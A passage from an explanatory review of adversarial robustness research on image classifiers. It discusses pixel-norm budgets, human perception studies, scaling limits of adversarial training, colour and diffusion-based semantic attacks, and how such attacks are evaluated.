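The limit also permits changes that remove a picture's content. A limit of half the pixel range is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, but smaller limits can also remove content if the contrast is low. With a limit of eight levels, an attacker can raise a value of 120 to 128 and lower a neighbouring value of 136 to 128, which erases the edge between them. A grey bird against a grey sky could disappear this way. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) similarly points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see even though the measured distance is small.

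### What people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested the second problem on 399 people. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw attacks meant to be inconspicuous, and a third saw pictures altered to mislead people as well as the network. For the MNIST digits, a researcher made the misleading pictures by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used PGD or a similar attack and adjusted structural similarity, an index of how alike two pictures look, raising it for the inconspicuous attacks and lowering it for the misleading ones. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

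| Size of the change | Unaltered | Inconspicuous attack | Misleading attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the last row, both attacks had the same ℓ∞ limit, but people were right more than twice as often about one set as about the other. The size of a change therefore doesn't determine whether the original label still applies. These limits are large, though. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and an ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the benchmark limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people within smaller limits.

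Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested the budgets in common use. They showed online workers an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column of the table gives an adversarially trained network's error rate on attacked photographs.

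| ℓ∞ budget | People who said "different" | Network's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.1% | 18.3% |
| 2/255 | 7% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |

The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 is close to invisible, while people often notice a change of 8/255. People can notice a change without being misled by it, so these figures don't show how many pictures they would label differently after the change.

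A different norm does not solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distances with people's judgements of when two pictures start to look different, and none matched. The closest was the ℓ3 norm, which lies between the two usual ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did better with the distance between the activations that two pictures produce in AlexNet. Across their attacks, this distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change, and some attacks now use it as their limit. But this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so the distance may still be poor at predicting whether people will notice the change in a single picture.

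### How far adversarial training can go

Evidence on the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 came from a study of a different question. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually make classifiers robust. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures from image-generating models. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from the scale of training:

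L = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + q)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + q)ᵈ

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The Fréchet inception distance q measures how much the artificial pictures differ from real ones, and is 0 for a perfect generator. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but the last term remains. That term is about 0.48 when q is 0 and 0.56 when q is 1.76, the value one of their generators achieved.

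The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. The best network size grows as the 0.48th power of the computation and the best dataset size as the 0.52nd, so with a hundred times as much computation, both should grow about tenfold. By this formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for an earlier record-holder with 267 million.

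Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million pictures. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter nearly three percentage points above the previous record. The record has since risen to 75.28%.

When they converted the predicted losses into accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with perfect training pictures and unlimited computation. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures is about the same, and calculated that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match it. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time about 3,000 years. Their own record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes the same type of network and training method, and either could improve. The estimate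 is good evidence that scaling alone is impractical, but weaker evidence that the ceiling is exactly 90%.

### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find possible causes of such a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked versions and then the originals, rating their confidence as high or low each time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

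The three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures on average, and GPT-4 about 44%. The researchers estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify the 7,371 pictures on which the attack had failed.

An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the right label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. The others no longer showed anything clearly. Misclassifying an invalid picture is not a real mistake, and leaving these pictures out raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

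The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals, so errors people make without any attack account for roughly a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may therefore be partly coincidental. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was aimed at the network. An attack aimed at people, like the one in Sharif and colleagues' test, could mislead them more often.

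Invalid pictures also explain only part of the network's failures. Of the 2,629 pictures it misclassified, 1,902 were still recognisable by the researchers' rule. Invalid pictures may be less of a problem for less robust networks, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Even a perfect measure of visibility would matter little if attackers don't care whether people notice the changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this objection to more than fifty papers on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce FGSM, was a co-author. The team sorted attackers by what limits them and looked for a realistic example of each.

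| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that people cannot detect | No compelling example found |
| Preserve the content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Deliver some chosen content | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

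Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping, so the pirate has no reason to limit the change to each pixel to eight grey levels. Many papers cite an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also tested Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network with an attack that leaves the digit unchanged but can change the background by any amount. They defined the background as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

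The simplest attack is to submit unmodified pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier, because it tends to lower the model's accuracy on them.

Goodfellow gives a different view in the same paper. Errors on clean pictures are scattered, whereas FGSM produces errors on demand, and many of them work on other models too. Whether a defence is worthwhile therefore depends on how often attackers appear. Let s be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who keeps to the budget, and assume that the best undefended CIFAR-10 network gets all of those wrong. The most robust network loses 5.9 percentage points on clean pictures and gains 75.28 on attacked ones, so it does better overall if

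75.28s > 5.9(1 − s), or s > 7.3%

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. But the gain depends on attackers keeping to the budget, and the objection is that they may not.

Privacy tools use hidden changes for a purpose that the 2018 paper did not consider. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) alter people's own photographs so that AI models cannot work out where they were taken. The change has to be hard to see, or it would spoil the photograph. Even so, the researchers regard pixel budgets as a poor fit, because changes strong enough to hide the location tend to leave visible marks, and invisible ones are too weak. The researchers instead alter the internal representation of an image-generating model.

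### Robustness against other changes

A network trained against attacks within an ℓ∞ budget might also resist other kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. They used the two norm-limited attacks, with budgets of 8/255 and 1, as well as one that warps the picture slightly and one that shifts its colours. The last column gives the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under all four attacks.

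| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |

Training against pixel noise helps considerably against recolouring but hardly at all against warping. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found the same pattern. Recolouring changes pixel values in place, as noise does, while warping moves content from one pixel to another, which can change pixel values a lot at edges.

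On ImageNet-100, the ℓ∞-trained network classified 55.7% of pictures correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 but only 3.7% under an ℓ2 attack of length 4.7. If the pictures have the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the ℓ∞ limit allows changes of up to 6.09 in ℓ2 length, so the ℓ2 attack lowered accuracy more despite its tighter limit on length. It could concentrate the change on the pixels that mattered most. People noticed the two attacks about equally often.

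Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget eventually makes networks less robust to attacks they haven't seen. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored networks against six attacks not seen in training, including artificial fog, snow and elastic warping. A score of 100 means that a network does as well, averaged over six attack strengths, as the best one trained against that attack.

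| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the ℓ∞ limit used in training increases to 4/255, robustness to both ℓ∞ attacks and unseen attacks rises. Beyond 8/255, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks continues to rise for a while but robustness to unseen attacks falls, so the network is specialising in one kind of change. Training with an ℓ2 limit did better against the unseen attacks, with a top score of 50.7.

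Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness against one type of change must reduce robustness against another. When they trained MNIST networks against three norms at once, robust accuracy reached only 50%, partly because of gradient masking. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against warping sometimes made networks more vulnerable to other attacks.

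Adversarial training helps against some random damage. Laidlaw and colleagues used an index of the extra errors that noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion cause on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 0.57 and the ordinary one 1.59. The benefit was small for weather effects alone (0.96 against 1.03). *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to such artificial damage is only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in the data.

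### Compression and purification

JPEG compression can also erase pixel noise, while larger changes may survive it. It describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. If a pattern has a strength of 12 and the program rounds to multiples of 40, an attack that raises the strength to 18 is lost, because both values round to 0.

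Compression protects a model only from attackers who ignore it. If the attacker raises the strength to 21, compression rounds it to 40 and makes the change larger. Kang and colleagues used this principle to build an attack that runs PGD on the strengths of the wave patterns instead of the pixel values, with a smooth approximation of the rounding. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, such an attack reduced the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 10.8%, although people noticed only 16% of the changes.

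Diffusion-based purification goes further than compression, because the image-generating model that removes the added noise also redraws the picture. The defence mixes in the noise as follows:

x_noisy = √k · (x + δ) + √(1 − k) · noise

With k = 0.9 and pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times as large at any one pixel. But random noise mostly cancels out across pixels, so for a linear score on a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size, the perturbation can have ten times the effect of the noise. Any protection therefore has to come mainly from the redrawing.

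More noise removes larger perturbations but also more of the picture. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) points out that the defender has to adjust the noise to the type of attack, which is impossible if the attack is unknown. The paper instead uses the generating model itself as the classifier. Three versions of this classified 87–94% of test images correctly under a warping attack, more than 50 percentage points above earlier methods. Such results need careful checking, because purification had also looked strong until researchers attacked it with accurate gradients. Attackers can also perturb more than pixels. Wang and colleagues report that the changes they make inside a generating model survive purification.

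### Why researchers keep the budget

The main argument for a norm budget is that anyone can check it. Two laboratories that report accuracy at 8/255 have set the same task, and a program can instantly confirm that an attack stayed within the budget. Checking that a picture "still looks like a horse" requires paying people to judge it, and they disagree with each other.

A budget also lets researchers label new test pictures automatically. If no change smaller than ε should alter the class, every picture within that distance of the original has the same label, so researchers can test a model on far more pictures than anyone could label by hand. The invalid CIFAR-10 pictures show that this rule sometimes fails at 8/255. A smaller budget would make such failures less common, but it would also exclude more harmless changes.

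Norm budgets also make proofs possible. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the input to a first-layer unit with weights w can change by at most ε‖w‖₁. A program can carry such bounds through the remaining layers and sometimes prove that no permitted change alters the answer. No comparable proof exists for the set of all pictures that look like a horse, because nobody can write that set down. Even within a norm budget, computing exact robustness is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network, and published robustness figures often turn out to be too high as a result.

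According to Gilmer and colleagues, norm-limited attacks were meant in the 2014 FGSM paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, with solutions that would hopefully carry over to harder problems. They conclude that the solutions haven't carried over. The best defences are trained directly on the measure used to test them, and the results on warping and background changes show how little protection this can give against other kinds of change.

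Failure under small pixel changes still reveals a flaw in a model, whether or not real attackers limit themselves to such changes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, people called 7% of pairs different at 2/255, only slightly more than the 4.1% for identical pairs. The same change raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 18.3% to 30.4%. A model that changes its answer when people see no difference is relying on something other than what they see.

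## Changing meaningful features instead of pixels

An attacker who gives up the pixel budget needs another rule for which changes are allowed. The usual rule is that people must still recognise what the picture shows. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any member of the set

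{ x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Here O is the set of pictures that look realistic to people, o(x) is the label people give picture x, and f(x) is the label the model gives it. The definition doesn't require an original picture, so it covers ordinary mistakes on untouched photographs as well as pictures the attacker creates from scratch. A semantic adversarial example is a narrower case, in which the attacker changes a meaningful property of an existing picture, such as its hue, pose or texture.

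### Colour, angle and position

People name objects by their shape more than by their colour, so a blue frog is still a frog. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used this to build an attack that changes only colour. They describe each pixel by its hue H (a position on the colour wheel), its saturation S (how colourful it is) and its value V (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack shifts every pixel's hue and saturation by the same amounts:

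H* = (H + δ_H) mod 1, S* = clip(S + δ_S, 0, 1), V* = V

Moving the hue a third of the way round the colour wheel turns a red pixel of (200, 50, 50) into a green one of (50, 200, 50). Two of the pixel's values each change by 150 grey levels, nearly 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts until one fools the network. The hue shift can take any value from the start, but the range for the saturation shift begins at zero and widens with each trial, because very grey or very vivid pictures look less natural. The attack uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks.

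| Network | Clean | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG-16, trained with random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Training against pixel noise barely helped, although in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests it helped considerably against their recolouring attack, ReColorAdv. This is probably because ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move. Training on shifted colours worked much better, though Hosseini and Poovendran expect such a network to remain vulnerable to other meaningful changes. They show examples in which the object is easy to recognise, but they did not ask people to label the pictures.

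ReColorAdv uses the gradient to learn a function from old colours to new ones that makes the model err. It applies the same function to every pixel, so pixels that matched before still match afterwards. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which presents a later colour attack, ReColorAdv uses a special colour space because equal steps in red, green and blue don't look equally large to people. Another attack, cAdv, changes the few hints that a network uses to colour black-and-white pictures. ColorFool, as *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes it, first divides the picture into regions to find those whose colours people are sensitive to. A face, for example, looks plausible in far fewer colours than a wall, which can be almost any colour.

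Rotating and shifting a picture requires only an angle and two distances, so an attacker can try 30 angles with 25 shifts each in 750 forward passes. Hosseini and Poovendran cite work in which these changes fooled convolutional networks, but point out that tilted objects and black borders can look unnatural.

### Searching a generator's inputs

A generative model gives the attacker far more to vary than two colour shifts or three coordinates. Song and colleagues used a class-conditional generator g(z, y), which turns a vector of random numbers z, called the latent, and a class y into a picture of that class. AdvGAN's generator adds a small change to an existing picture, whereas this one draws a new picture. The attack has five steps:

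1. Train the generator together with a second classifier, c, that learns to recognise the class of each picture.
2. Choose a class s to draw, a wrong label t and a random latent z⁰.
3. Starting from z⁰, follow the gradient for 100 to 500 steps to lower the loss below.
4. If the target model still doesn't answer t, start again from a new z⁰.
5. Show the finished picture to five people, and count a success if the majority label it s.

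The loss has three terms:

L = −ln f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ ln c(s | g(z, s))

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident in t. The second penalises any of the m latent entries that moves more than ε from its starting value, which keeps the search from always ending at the same picture. The third rewards pictures that the second classifier still assigns to class s.

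The attack still uses the input gradient. It backpropagates this gradient through the generator, as AdvGAN's training does, but uses the result to change z instead of the generator's weights. It follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the penalty on z replaces projection. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed FGSM's success to the score being nearly linear in the pixel values, and Song and colleagues attribute this attack's success to the score being nearly linear in z.

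The third term was less important than the design suggests. In the published settings, λ₂ is zero for every MNIST run, so only the generator kept the digit in its intended class.

The human labellers could also answer that a picture showed no valid class. On ordinary MNIST digits, their majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. The table gives success rates against three adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA task is to label celebrity faces as male or female. The last column is for a version of the attack that also adds pixel noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA.

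| Data | Pixel attack | Generated pictures | Generated pictures with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns measure different things. The pixel attack's rate is the share of test images it turned into errors. The search for generated pictures restarts until the network mislabels one, so the network had already mislabelled every picture shown to the labellers. The 85.2% is the share of those pictures in which people saw the intended digit. The result shows that adversarially trained networks misclassify many recognisable digits outside their perturbation budget, but it doesn't show how often a single search succeeds.

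Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks with mathematical guarantees. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most 35.0% for one network and 5.8% for the other. The generated pictures succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. The guarantees cover only small changes to existing images, so these results don't contradict them. Success varied with the digit. When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, people confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures.

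When people saw a generated digit and a real one, they picked out the generated digit 77–78% of the time. They picked out PGD images 88–93% of the time when the PGD budget was large enough to give a similar attack success rate.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Many of these models work on a latent, a compressed form of the picture that a decoder turns back into pixels. An attacker can push each denoising step in a harmful direction, or change the latent once and let the model finish the picture.

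Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, set out a derivation of the first method. The attacker wants pictures that the diffusion model considers likely and that the target model labels t, so the derivation multiplies two probabilities:

p_adv(x) ∝ exp(−c · J(θ, x, t)) · p_diffusion(x)

where c sets the strength of the attack. At each of T denoising steps, the diffusion model draws the next latent from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If a straight line replaces the loss, as in the derivation of FGSM, the multiplication moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged:

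new mean = μ − (c/T) · Σ · ∇J(θ, x̂, t)

Here x̂ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture, and the gradient is with respect to the latent. Suppose one latent value has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, the loss has slope −2 there, and c/T is 1. The mean then moves to 0.52. With variance 0.001 it would move only to 0.502, so the attack has less influence where the diffusion model allows less variation.

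Diff-PGD, which Haotian Xue and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps more of the original method. Let D be the noising and denoising pass of diffusion-based purification. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, D(xₖ), y)) )

This is PGD, except that the target model receives D(xₖ) instead of xₖ. The diffusion model D tends to erase patterns that don't occur in natural pictures, so only changes that survive it help the attack. The attacker submits D(x) at the end. Because projection happens before this last pass through D, the submitted picture can exceed the perturbation budget.

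Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that backpropagating through a diffusion model may produce an adversarial example for that model instead of the classifier. The diffusion model then generates something other than what the attacker asked for.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues start from a written description, such as "a dog sitting on the floor", rather than a photograph. Before each late denoising step, their method previews the finished picture by taking one to four large denoising jumps. It computes the classifier's loss on the preview, adjusts the latent and then takes the normal small step. It also denoises an unattacked copy and limits the Euclidean distance between the two. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, four jumps raised the average success rate across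 target classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%. A more accurate preview gives the early steps a more useful gradient, which leaves the diffusion model more time to turn the change into natural-looking content.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, address the memory that such attacks need. Backpropagation normally stores the result of every denoising step. Their method carries two copies of the latent, a and b, and mixes them at each step so that the attacker can recover earlier values exactly:

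a′ = pa + (1 − p)b, b′ = pb + (1 − p)a′

With p = 0.9, a = 2 and b = 1, this gives a′ = 1.9 and b′ = 1.09. Working backwards gives b = (1.09 − 0.19)/0.9 = 1 and a = (1.9 − 0.1)/0.9 = 2. The program can therefore recompute each step as needed, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. The attack applies 20 signed steps with momentum to the latent, using the update that Dong and colleagues introduced for pixels.

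The table shows the average success rate against ten other ImageNet networks for each of four surrogates. Swin-B is a transformer, and Mixer-B is built from fully connected layers. The rates include the 10.6% of pictures that the networks misclassify on average without an attack.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM, a signed pixel attack | 48.7% | 38.7% | 55.1% | 25.4% |
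| ReColorAdv | 39.4% | 31.3% | 38.4% | 31.3% |
| cAdv | 40.9% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Best earlier diffusion attack | 60.9% | 42.1% | 64.2% | 55.2% |
| Pan and colleagues | 62.7% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% |

The diffusion attacks transfer better than the colour attacks, but the newest leads its best rival by less than two percentage points. Pan and colleagues also restrict the change to coarse patterns in the latent, which they say improves transfer. In their own test, the restriction lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0% and made the change less visible as measured by LPIPS, a distance between the features a network extracts from two pictures. The restriction might still improve transfer at equal visibility, but the test doesn't establish that. Their attack's clearest advantage is against purification, which removed 6.8% of its success, compared with 52.4% for a pixel attack with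 varied inputs.

Chen and colleagues avoid surrogates by querying the target for its class probabilities. They estimate the gradient from how the probabilities change when they nudge the latent in random directions, and then take projected signed steps. With 720 queries per picture, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%, while the best transfer attack reduced it to 17.7%. On four adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell to 9.6%.

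The same idea extends to LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A LiDAR scan can be arranged as a picture in which each pixel stores a distance. In *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that label every pixel of such a picture as road, car, building and so on. Their diffusion model generates a scan from a map of labels. From halfway through denoising, the attack pushes the latent along the gradient of the labelling loss, with the gradient rescaled to a fixed length.

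Accuracy here is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas of each class. The table shows how much accuracy fell on the surrogate and on a second network, compared with generated scans without an attack. SegPGD is a version of PGD for segmentation. The last column measures the distance from real scans, and lower is better.

| Attack | Surrogate | Second network | Distance from real scans |
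|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, medium | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, strong | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 207.5 |
| SegPGD, 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues emphasise that their medium attack transfers better than SegPGD with a budget of 0.004. But with a budget of 0.016, SegPGD does more damage to both networks than even their strong attack, and its scans stay closer to real ones. The percentages are also measured from a very low starting point. On generated scans without any attack, the surrogate scored only 9.19 out of 100 and the second network 18.91. The strong attack lowered the surrogate's score to about 3.

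### Whose mistake is it?

An attack that can change what a picture shows may also change its correct label, so researchers can't assume that the label still applies. Suppose that a generator draws the wrong digit 2% of the time and the classifier is perfect. A search for pictures where the classifier's output differs from the intended label would find only the generator's mistakes, and each would look like a successful attack.

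Some attacks make such mistakes more likely. One of Chen and colleagues' variants steers the diffusion model towards the class that the target model ranks second. It reduced average accuracy to as little as 6.1%, but they warn that it can add features of the competing class. For example, a picture of a dog might acquire so many features of a wolf that the label "wolf" may no longer be wrong.

Hu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to generate a harmless twin alongside each adversarial picture and count only the pairs in which the classifier recognises the twin:

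relative success = (pairs with the twin right and the attacked version wrong) / (pairs with the twin right)

The correction made a large difference when they generated three-dimensional objects and filmed them rotating. The classifier recognised only 21.5% of the harmless objects and 2.8% of the attacked ones. Counting every error as a success would give the attack a success rate of 97.2%, even though the classifier also failed to recognise most of the harmless objects. The relative success rate was 92.2%, which corresponds to about 20% of all the objects.

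The twin shows that the classifier could recognise a similar object, but it doesn't establish that the attacked version still depicts the same thing. Hu and colleagues therefore also report how alike the twins are. The LPIPS distance was 0.258 for the three-dimensional objects, compared with about 0.03 for their pictures.

Their second remedy is to use broader labels. Mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark is a small error, and a generated shark may well resemble both. They group the ImageNet classes with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and count an attack as successful only if the model's answer falls outside the original label's group. Using a ResNet-50 surrogate, their success rate was 62.0% with the original labels and 47.9% with the broader ones.

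### Human tests and their cost

Asking people is the most direct check, but it takes many judgements. Song and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of the 90 pairs of different MNIST digits, so five votes per picture came to 45,000 judgements for one version of the attack on one network.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define unrestricted examples more strictly than Song and colleagues do. Their definition starts from an original that the model classifies correctly and sets three conditions:

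- most people give the altered picture the same label as the original;
- the model gives it a different label;
- people's average rating of how real it looks differs from that of real pictures by no more than a tolerance Δ.

They tested the third condition for six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if a statistical test showed that the average ratings of real and altered pictures were within 0.2 of each other. Failing to find a difference would not have been enough, because a small study can miss a real one.

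| Attack | Model fooled | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

No attack passed, and the smallest gap, 1.11, was more than five times the tolerance. The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest to notice. The test was demanding because the participants knew they were looking for modified pictures and because fooling a robust network takes larger changes. It measured only whether people noticed a change, so a picture of a blue frog can fail it and still be an unrestricted adversarial example by Song and colleagues' definition. The study did not test the first condition, that people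 keep the original label, although Fazlija and colleagues observed that ACA's pictures only vaguely resembled the originals.

A study of one attack costs about £215 with this method. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a substitute rater, which would cost about $4.90 for 2,966 pictures. It flagged 89–95% of the altered pictures from four attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. GPT-4o can therefore rule out an obviously visible attack cheaply, but passing its check is only weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice.

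### Comparing attacks without a shared budget

Each unrestricted attack has its own strength setting, such as a distance in latent space or a weight on the gradient, so one attack can look better than another simply because it changes the image more.

Researchers often try to correct for this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. But the same attack can score differently when different teams run it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ACA has the lowest FID of the earlier attacks, at 64.8. In Pan and colleagues' tests on the same kind of data, its FID is between 76.6 and 85.3, well above that of most other diffusion attacks. The two teams used different sets of surrogates, and perhaps different settings.

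Automatic measures can also conflict with human judgements. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, a close relative of FID ranked Natural Color Fool's pictures as the most realistic of the six, while people rated them the least real. Even the best of 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. Pan and colleagues include LPIPS in the loss that their attack minimises, so the attack is partly optimised to score well on LPIPS.

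Hu and colleagues run their attack at several strengths and plot success against visible change, so readers can compare methods at equal visibility. Pan and colleagues fix a maximum LPIPS distance of 0.14 in one comparison. Both approaches restore a kind of budget, but its units match human judgement only loosely. Fazlija and colleagues' tolerance of 0.2 rating points is closer to what people see, but applying it to a new attack requires about 50 paid participants.
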